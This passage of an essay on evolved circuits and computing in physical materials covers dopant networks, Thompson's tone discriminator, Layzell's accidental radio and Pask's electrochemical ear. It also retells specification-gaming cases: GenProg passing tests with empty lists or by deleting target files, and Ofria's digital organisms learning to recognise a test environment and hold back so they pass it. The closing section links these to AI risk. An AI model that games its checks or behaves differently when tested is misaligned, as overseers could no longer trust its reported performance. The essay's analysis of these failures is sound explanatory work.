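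Chen and colleagues moved the idea to silicon in *Classification with a Disordered Dopant-Atom Network in Silicon* (2020). A dopant is a foreign atom, here boron, added to silicon to change how it conducts. Charge travels between electrodes by hopping from one dopant atom to another. The atoms lie in random positions, but voltages on the control electrodes change which hops are easy, and so how the output current responds to the inputs.

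XOR and XNOR gates are the usual first test because a linear device cannot produce them. Suppose the output current is

I = ax + by + c,

where x and y are the inputs, each 0 or 1. For an XOR gate, the currents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both be higher than those for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the first two currents add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the other two. Two numbers can't both be larger than two others that have the same sum. A device that works as an XOR gate must therefore respond nonlinearly, and in the dopant network the material itself provides the nonlinearity.

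Unlike the tone discriminator, this behaviour can be simulated reasonably well. *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic* (2023) modelled the individual hops and examined how the currents for the four input combinations vary together as the control voltages change. The pattern in two simulated devices agreed fairly well with the pattern in a computer model of a real device, and it depended strongly on how symmetrically the dopants were arranged. So different devices can have a similar overall capacity for logic, but each has its own random arrangement of dopants, and the voltages that make one device an XOR gate can't be expected to work on another.

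### Dopant devices at room temperature

Early dopant devices worked best at very low temperatures, because they became nearly linear at room temperature. Leaving out two manufacturing steps solved this problem. The original process used hydrofluoric acid to clean the silicon surface, then gentle heating to repair some of the resulting defects. *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026) compares devices made this way with devices made without either step. The untreated devices were strongly nonlinear at room temperature, and one of them worked as an XOR and an XNOR gate.

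*In-Materia Speech Recognition* (2024) had already used devices of this type to process spoken words. The devices respond differently to different frequencies and retain a trace of their input for some milliseconds, partly because of their own resistance and capacitance. Thompson's task required this kind of memory. The 2024 researchers measured it and chose the device because of it, whereas Thompson and Layzell had to look for it after the circuit had evolved.

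The devices work at room temperature, but they may not tolerate changes in temperature. *In-Materia Speech Recognition* reports an activation energy of about 0.4 electronvolts for them, a measure of how strongly heat helps charge to move. If their conductance follows the standard exponential law, it would increase by about 70% between 20 and 30 °C. Voltages found at one temperature might therefore need adjusting at another, unless the relevant outputs all shift together.

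Researchers have also changed how they find the voltages. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) measures how a device with seven inputs and one output responds and trains a computer model to imitate it, rather than evolving the voltages on the device. The model is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in each voltage would affect the result. It can then improve all the voltages together without testing thousands of random mutations.

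This is a kind of extrinsic search, but its model comes from measurements of a real device and so includes effects that nobody has explained. The program also adds random noise to the model's output during training, to allow for physical noise and errors in the model. This makes a solution that depends on exact values less likely to survive, as in Miller and Hartmann's messy gates. However, the model cannot include effects that the measurements missed, and a different device would need its own measurements.

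Stability is still the main obstacle to using such materials outside the laboratory. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of computing in physical materials, notes that their properties drift, change with age and depend on the surroundings. It recommends calibrating regularly and looking for applications that suit each material's limits, rather than one general solution.

### Materials that grow or reproduce

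In most of these devices, the search adjusts voltages and the material stays the same. Two recent lines of research would let the material change too. One uses conducting polymers that grow in water as branching threads, called dendrites, between electrodes. *Hardware Implementation of Tunable Fractional-Order Capacitors by Morphogenesis of Conducting Polymer Dendrites* (2025) proposes using low voltages to read a dendrite's state and higher ones to make it grow further. *Chemical Control for the Morphogenesis of Conducting Polymer Dendrites in Water* (2025) adds that dendrites can solve classification tasks. Growth makes an ordinary genetic algorithm harder to use, because a dendrite that has grown in an unhelpful direction may have to be replaced, whereas an FPGA can quickly return to an earlier configuration.

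The other uses DNA. *Directed evolution effectively selects for DNA based physical reservoir computing networks* (2025) describes a network of beads joined by DNA strands, in which the DNA sequence determines the connections. Biochemists can already copy DNA with mutations and select the best-performing versions, so the same molecules could serve as both the genotype and the circuit. So far the researchers have only simulated the evolution of these networks. They would still have to show that a physical version gives the same answer when it repeats a computation.

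## What do the experiments show about search and designers' models?

Thompson and Layzell each wrote a scoring formula and let a search find circuits that scored well on it. Neither of them specified how the circuits should work, and several of the results relied on effects that no circuit diagram showed. The argument that explains this does not depend on the details of any chip:

1. The search keeps or discards a circuit according to a measurement of what the whole circuit does. In the tone experiment, as Thompson notes, it used no other criterion.
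2. What a physical circuit does depends on everything that acts on it, including stray capacitance, temperature and the equipment attached to it.
3. If a random change makes one of these effects raise the score, the search tends to keep the change, whether or not anyone has described the effect.
4. A designer's model leaves out some of these effects. The search can therefore arrive at circuits that rely on effects absent from the model.

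We can write a circuit's score as

S = M + U,

where M is the score that the designer's model predicts and U is the difference that the real hardware makes. Someone who designs from the model can only try to raise M. The rules of digital design keep U close to zero, so that M is a reliable guide. A search on real hardware responds to S, so a mutation that raises U by 0.01 is worth as much to it as one that raises M by 0.01.

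For example, the tone discriminator's first ancestor to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as its predecessor, so in a logical model they differed only in U. The formula also shows why an evolved circuit may get worse when it is moved to other cells, because only U changes.

The experiments show only that a search can produce circuits that rely on unmodelled effects. The search doesn't favour such circuits. When Thompson and Layzell made an optional clock signal available in a later search, the resulting circuit matched its digital simulation exactly, so it apparently relied little, if at all, on unmodelled effects.

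### What the argument requires

According to Bird and Layzell, selection can turn a device's parts into new sensors only if the device is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed functions and are sensitive to many kinds of influence. The same properties matter for unmodelled effects in general.

Testing on real hardware is not enough. Bird and colleagues point out that a design divided into well-specified functional blocks, such as a fully clocked circuit, has the same limits in the real world as in a simulation.

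The search also needs a path of small improvements. In Thompson's early attempts with a logic threshold and Layzell's preliminary runs, the useful effects were available, but no small step towards them raised the score.

Finally, the effect has to last. If an influence helps a circuit in one test and disappears before the next, selection can't keep favoring circuits that use it. The PC that ran Layzell's search was on during every test, so at least one possible source of interference was always present.

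### Unmodelled physics and a flawed score

The tone discriminator and the radio circuits both used physics that their designers had not foreseen, and people often present them together as examples of a search outdoing its designers. However, only the tone discriminator did what its designer, Thompson, wanted. Layzell's radio circuits scored well because the scoring formula could not distinguish a frequency that a circuit generated from one that it received.

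Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, make a similar distinction. They collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search, and they put flawed scoring formulas in one category and legitimate but unexpected solutions in another. The tone discriminator is in the second category. (Their retelling claims more than Thompson did. They write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, and they present electromagnetic coupling as established, when it was one of his two guesses.)

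A score can be flawed even when no unmodelled physics is involved. In one of the anecdotes, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, on a buggy sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that passed every test by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

The two questions are therefore independent, and the experiments supply a case for each combination.

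| | Did the intended task | Scored well without doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on effects outside the designer's model | Tone discriminator | Evolved radio |
| Needed no such effects | Thompson and Layzell's circuit with an optional clock | GenProg's empty list |

The two problems have different remedies. A longer test would have lowered the radio's score, because its signal was steady only briefly. The tone discriminator already did its task well for as long as anyone watched, so a longer test would not have made it work reliably on other chips. To make it portable, Thompson had to test candidates on more chips.

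The boundary between the two problems depends on what the designer intended. If Thompson had wanted a circuit for any XC6216, a formula that used only one group of cells would have been incomplete too, and his circuit would belong partly in the right-hand column. Lehman and colleagues observe that formulas often omit what experts take for granted. They describe a search by Gagné and others for an optical lens system, which produced a design that beat two earlier ones by a factor of two. The design met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

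### Ear bones and alphabets

Bird and Layzell were more interested in the radio as a sensor than as a scoring error. They define a novel sensor as one that responds to something in the environment that the organism or device had not used before. Such sensors have appeared many times in nature, often from parts that served another purpose.

Their example is the middle ear. In fish, a bone called the hyomandibular supported the gills and later propped up the jaw. In early four-legged animals, it still gave structural support but also carried vibrations, and over time it became finer and better at carrying them. In mammals, it and two former jaw bones link the eardrum to a smaller membrane, the oval window of the inner ear. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same force produces more pressure on the smaller membrane. In a cat, the eardrum has about 35 times the area of the oval window,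 which multiplies the pressure by about 35. Without this increase, much of the sound energy would bounce back out of the ear.

Bird and Layzell contrast engineering with evolution, which the biologist François Jacob called tinkering. An engineer starts from a clear goal and insulates parts from one another to avoid side effects. A tinkerer uses whatever is available, and a side effect of one part may become the main function of another. The tracks on Layzell's board, for example, were meant to connect components but ended up working as an aerial.

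Bird and colleagues place the radio in a scheme by Peter Cariani, who studied how devices could acquire their own categories of perception. The simplest devices have fixed responses. Others can learn new connections between their existing inputs and actions. The most flexible can acquire new basic elements, or primitives, such as a new sense. Bird and colleagues compare primitives to letters, in that a learning device can form new words but only the most flexible kind can add new letters.

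A standard Khepera, a small research robot, has 16 light and infrared sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings, so together they have about 10⁴⁸ possible states. A learning program could choose an action for any of these states, but however long it learned, the robot would not hear anything. Cariani (1998) argues that a device gains "epistemic autonomy" from its designers to the extent that it can choose its own primitives. He thinks this is useful when the designer doesn't know which features of the environment matter for a task.

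### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way, the electrochemical ear that Gordon Pask presented in 1958. Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to an electrical supply. Threads of metallic iron tended to form where the most current flowed. A thread has a lower resistance than the solution, so it drew more current and grew, while threads that carried no current dissolved in the acid. The supply limited the total current, so the threads competed for it.

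To train the system, Pask connected some electrodes to an output device and increased the current supply when the output was what he wanted. The extra current allowed more growth but did not specify what should grow. Thompson searched a population of encoded designs, whereas Pask used current to favour some changes over others in a single, continually changing structure that had no encoded design.

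*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) describes how the ear came about. One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend and fellow cybernetician Stafford Beer were testing how the threads responded to damage. They cut pieces out of some threads, and when they applied a current, the gaps moved along the threads from one electrode towards the other until they closed. The two men wanted a disturbance the system was less prepared for, and Pask suggested sound. They hung a microphone out of the window above Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic. Beer recalled that Pask watched the cell and said, "It's growing an ear."

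In later experiments, Pask grew a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and then, with more training, distinguished it from a 100 Hz tone. This took about half a day. He also reported systems that could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

The evidence for all this is much weaker than for Thompson's circuit. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the system. Bird and Di Paolo say that clear information about the experimental details is lacking, and they know of no independent replication. Their account also does not settle whether the threads themselves responded to sound. If the microphone's signal reached the dish through a wire, the microphone detected the sound, and the threads came to filter an electrical signal that Pask had provided. Beer called the result a "filter". If the sound shook the liquid directly, as Pask's original suggestion implies, the threads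 themselves may have become sensitive to it. The claims about magnetism and acidity avoid this problem, but even less detail about them has been published.

Few people have continued this work. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, attributes this mainly to robots' sensors being unable to change physically. He proposes a layer between the robot and the world that combines very general sensors with software that searches for useful ways to interpret their signals. One candidate sensor measures electric fields from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. Such a layer could detect many things that its designer had not considered, but the designer would still have chosen the sensor. Braccini had not built the system, and he leaves open whether it could go beyond new combinations of existing elements.

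### Could a simulation produce a new sensor?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is "practically impossible" to simulate the evolution of a novel sensor. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. Whoever writes the simulation has to state how each stimulus affects the simulated device.
2. They include only the stimuli they consider relevant, because including everything would take too much computation.
3. The possible interactions between the device and its surroundings are therefore fixed before the search begins.
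4. The search can select an interaction from this list, but it cannot add one. According to Bird and Layzell, selecting from a finite list that someone else wrote is not the same as constructing a sensor.

One reply is that instead of a list of sensors, a simulation could contain the laws of electromagnetism, the shape of the board's tracks, the resistance of an open switch and a few PCs that emit interference. A search in this simulation could find Layzell's radio even if the programmer had never thought of using a track as an aerial.

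I think this reply succeeds against the claim that such a simulation is impossible in principle. The physical world also limits what a device can respond to, since no circuit can detect something that does not affect matter. But an experimenter on real hardware doesn't have to know or write down which physical influences a circuit could respond to. "Novel" then means new to the device and its designer, and a rich enough simulation could also produce something new in that sense. In 2003, Bird and colleagues were more cautious than Bird and Layzell had been, and called it undecided whether pure computation can generate new primitives.

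The practical argument is much stronger, and Layzell's own circuits support it. The evolved oscillators failed in simulation, even when the simulation included all the parasitic capacitance that he and Bird expected. The NOT gate that depended on an oscilloscope did work in simulation, but only because Layzell already knew that the oscilloscope mattered. A model can reproduce an effect once someone knows to include it, but it is difficult to know which effects to include before the search begins.

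Layzell's board had 48 wires, so a stray signal might pass between any of 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs. If ten objects in the room could each affect every wire, that would add another 480 possible influences. The programmer would need a realistic strength for every one of these, even though most would make no difference, because nobody could tell in advance which ones would.

Testing on real hardware can limit how many designs researchers can try. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) discusses swimming robots that John Long and colleagues used to study how backbones evolved. Because the robots swam in real water, the researchers did not have to model the complicated flow around their tails. But they had to make each new tail by hand, and they evolved three robots for ten generations, or about 30 designs. Thompson could test up to 250,000 because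 loading a new circuit took almost no time. For most machines, researchers must choose between testing many designs in an incomplete model and testing a few on real hardware.

### Errors in simulators

Searches in simulation often produce results their programmers did not foresee, so a simulation can contain more than its author had in mind. Lehman and colleagues describe several searches that exploited errors in simulated physics.

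In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, and some of those he scored on swimming twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water. His simulator used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This is accurate for slow movements, but the errors add up for fast ones. For a simple mass on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

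1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω measures how fast the mass oscillates and Δt is the length of a step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% in 100 steps. If the mass oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows to 2.7 times its original value in the same number of steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, but the example shows how rapid twitching could yield energy from nowhere.

Another simulator, which Nick Cheney and colleagues used for soft robots, took longer time steps when a robot's body had fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed those cells out, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. In a third case, Robert Feldt's search for a way to stop aircraft on a carrier deck produced forces so large that their values overflowed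 and the program recorded them as zero. The program therefore gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the plane.

These cases show that a search can go beyond its designer's model even without real hardware. The search responds to the score the program actually computes, which can differ from the score the programmer believes it computes. In the formula S = M + U, U can therefore come from a programming error as well as from physics.

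But these simulator exploits do not refute Bird and Layzell's practical point. A simulated creature that exploits errors in Euler's method is using a flaw in the simulator, so its trick would fail in real water. The tone discriminator used a real physical effect that had not been modelled, so it worked on the bench, at least on the chip where it evolved. Sims could also fix his simulator once he had found the error, whereas Thompson could not remove stray capacitance from silicon.

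Some software searches have exploited parts of the computer outside the program being tested. In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files on the computer. One candidate deleted those files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making moves very far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The designers had overlooked the computer's files in the first case and its memory in the second, as Layzell had overlooked the oscilloscope.

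A simulated organism can also evolve an unplanned way to recognise a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. His program measured each mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always used the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. When he randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test.

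In Bird and colleagues' analogy, this was a new word rather than a new letter, because the organisms could already read those inputs. Yet it surprised Ofria and defeated his experiment. A search can therefore produce something its designer failed to anticipate without producing a truly new sensor, and whether the designer anticipated the result may matter more to someone who has to rely on it.

### How much can a few circuits prove?

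The main conclusion is that a search can use effects outside the designer's model, and one well-established case is enough to support it. The NOT gate is probably the clearest case, because Layzell confirmed the oscilloscope's role both on the board and in simulation. More general conclusions are open to the objection that there are very few circuits. Most of the detailed analysis concerns one tone discriminator, and nobody has published how many of Layzell's circuits were radios.

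A few cases can't show how often evolutionary search exploits physics that designers ignored. Lehman and colleagues' collection does not help much, because they chose the most striking of 90 submissions. These experienced researchers believe that flawed scoring is probably the most common way evolutionary search surprises its users, but they did not count the searches in which nothing odd happened.

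A more serious problem is that no one has identified what stored the length of a pulse in the tone discriminator. There is good evidence that the effect was unmodelled in the sense that the digital model left it out, but it could still be known physics. The leading guess is stray capacitance, which is standard textbook material, and a sufficiently detailed analogue model might reproduce the circuit.

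Bird and Di Paolo say such explanations are so often incomplete partly because, as the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg observed, it is easier to build something with complicated behaviour than to work out how an existing thing produces its behaviour. A search increases the difference because it can build a circuit without anyone understanding the intermediate steps. One response is to relax only a few design rules at a time, so that most of what engineers know still applies to the result. Pask preferred to learn about a complex system by interacting with it, as an animal trainer does. Interacting with a circuit can show an engineer how to get useful behaviour from it, but the engineer would still want to know when it might fail.

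Thompson's search is better described as selecting circuits whose behaviour depended on certain physical effects than as "discovering" physics. Thompson and Layzell later discovered some of those effects. Bird and Di Paolo wonder whether evolved circuits are invented or discovered. Thompson's genetic algorithm stored strings of bits and their scores. It contained no description of capacitance or delay, and it could not have applied what happened in one circuit to a different task. Even when a circuit was moved to other cells of the same chip, the algorithm needed further rounds of testing to restore perfect performance.

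### The radio in writing about AI

The radio has become a minor example in discussions of artificial intelligence. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions it in passing in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about the risks of highly capable AI. The article describes it as a useful example for explaining such issues to people outside the field. Lehman and colleagues draw a similar lesson from evolutionary search in general, which they compare to a genie that grants wishes literally.

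The experiments support this lesson and a more specific warning that a list of a device's intended inputs may omit things that can affect it. To isolate Layzell's board from its surroundings, an engineer would have had to consider the tracks and the open switches as well as the input terminals.

Half of the 20 runs produced successful oscillators, but *Animals vs Robots* says the search built a radio "instead" of an oscillator, which makes the radio sound like the outcome of the whole experiment. The software had no information about the room. It made random changes to switches, and some of the circuits that happened to pick up a signal scored well. The article's reference to the software's "strategy" could wrongly suggest that it knew about the PCs and decided to use them.

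This limits what we can infer from the radio about more capable systems. An AI system that understood electronics might look for an aerial deliberately, and might not need thousands of scored trials to find one. The radio shows that parts of an ordinary circuit board can work as an aerial, but not whether an AI system would look for them, or how well it would succeed without a score to guide each step.
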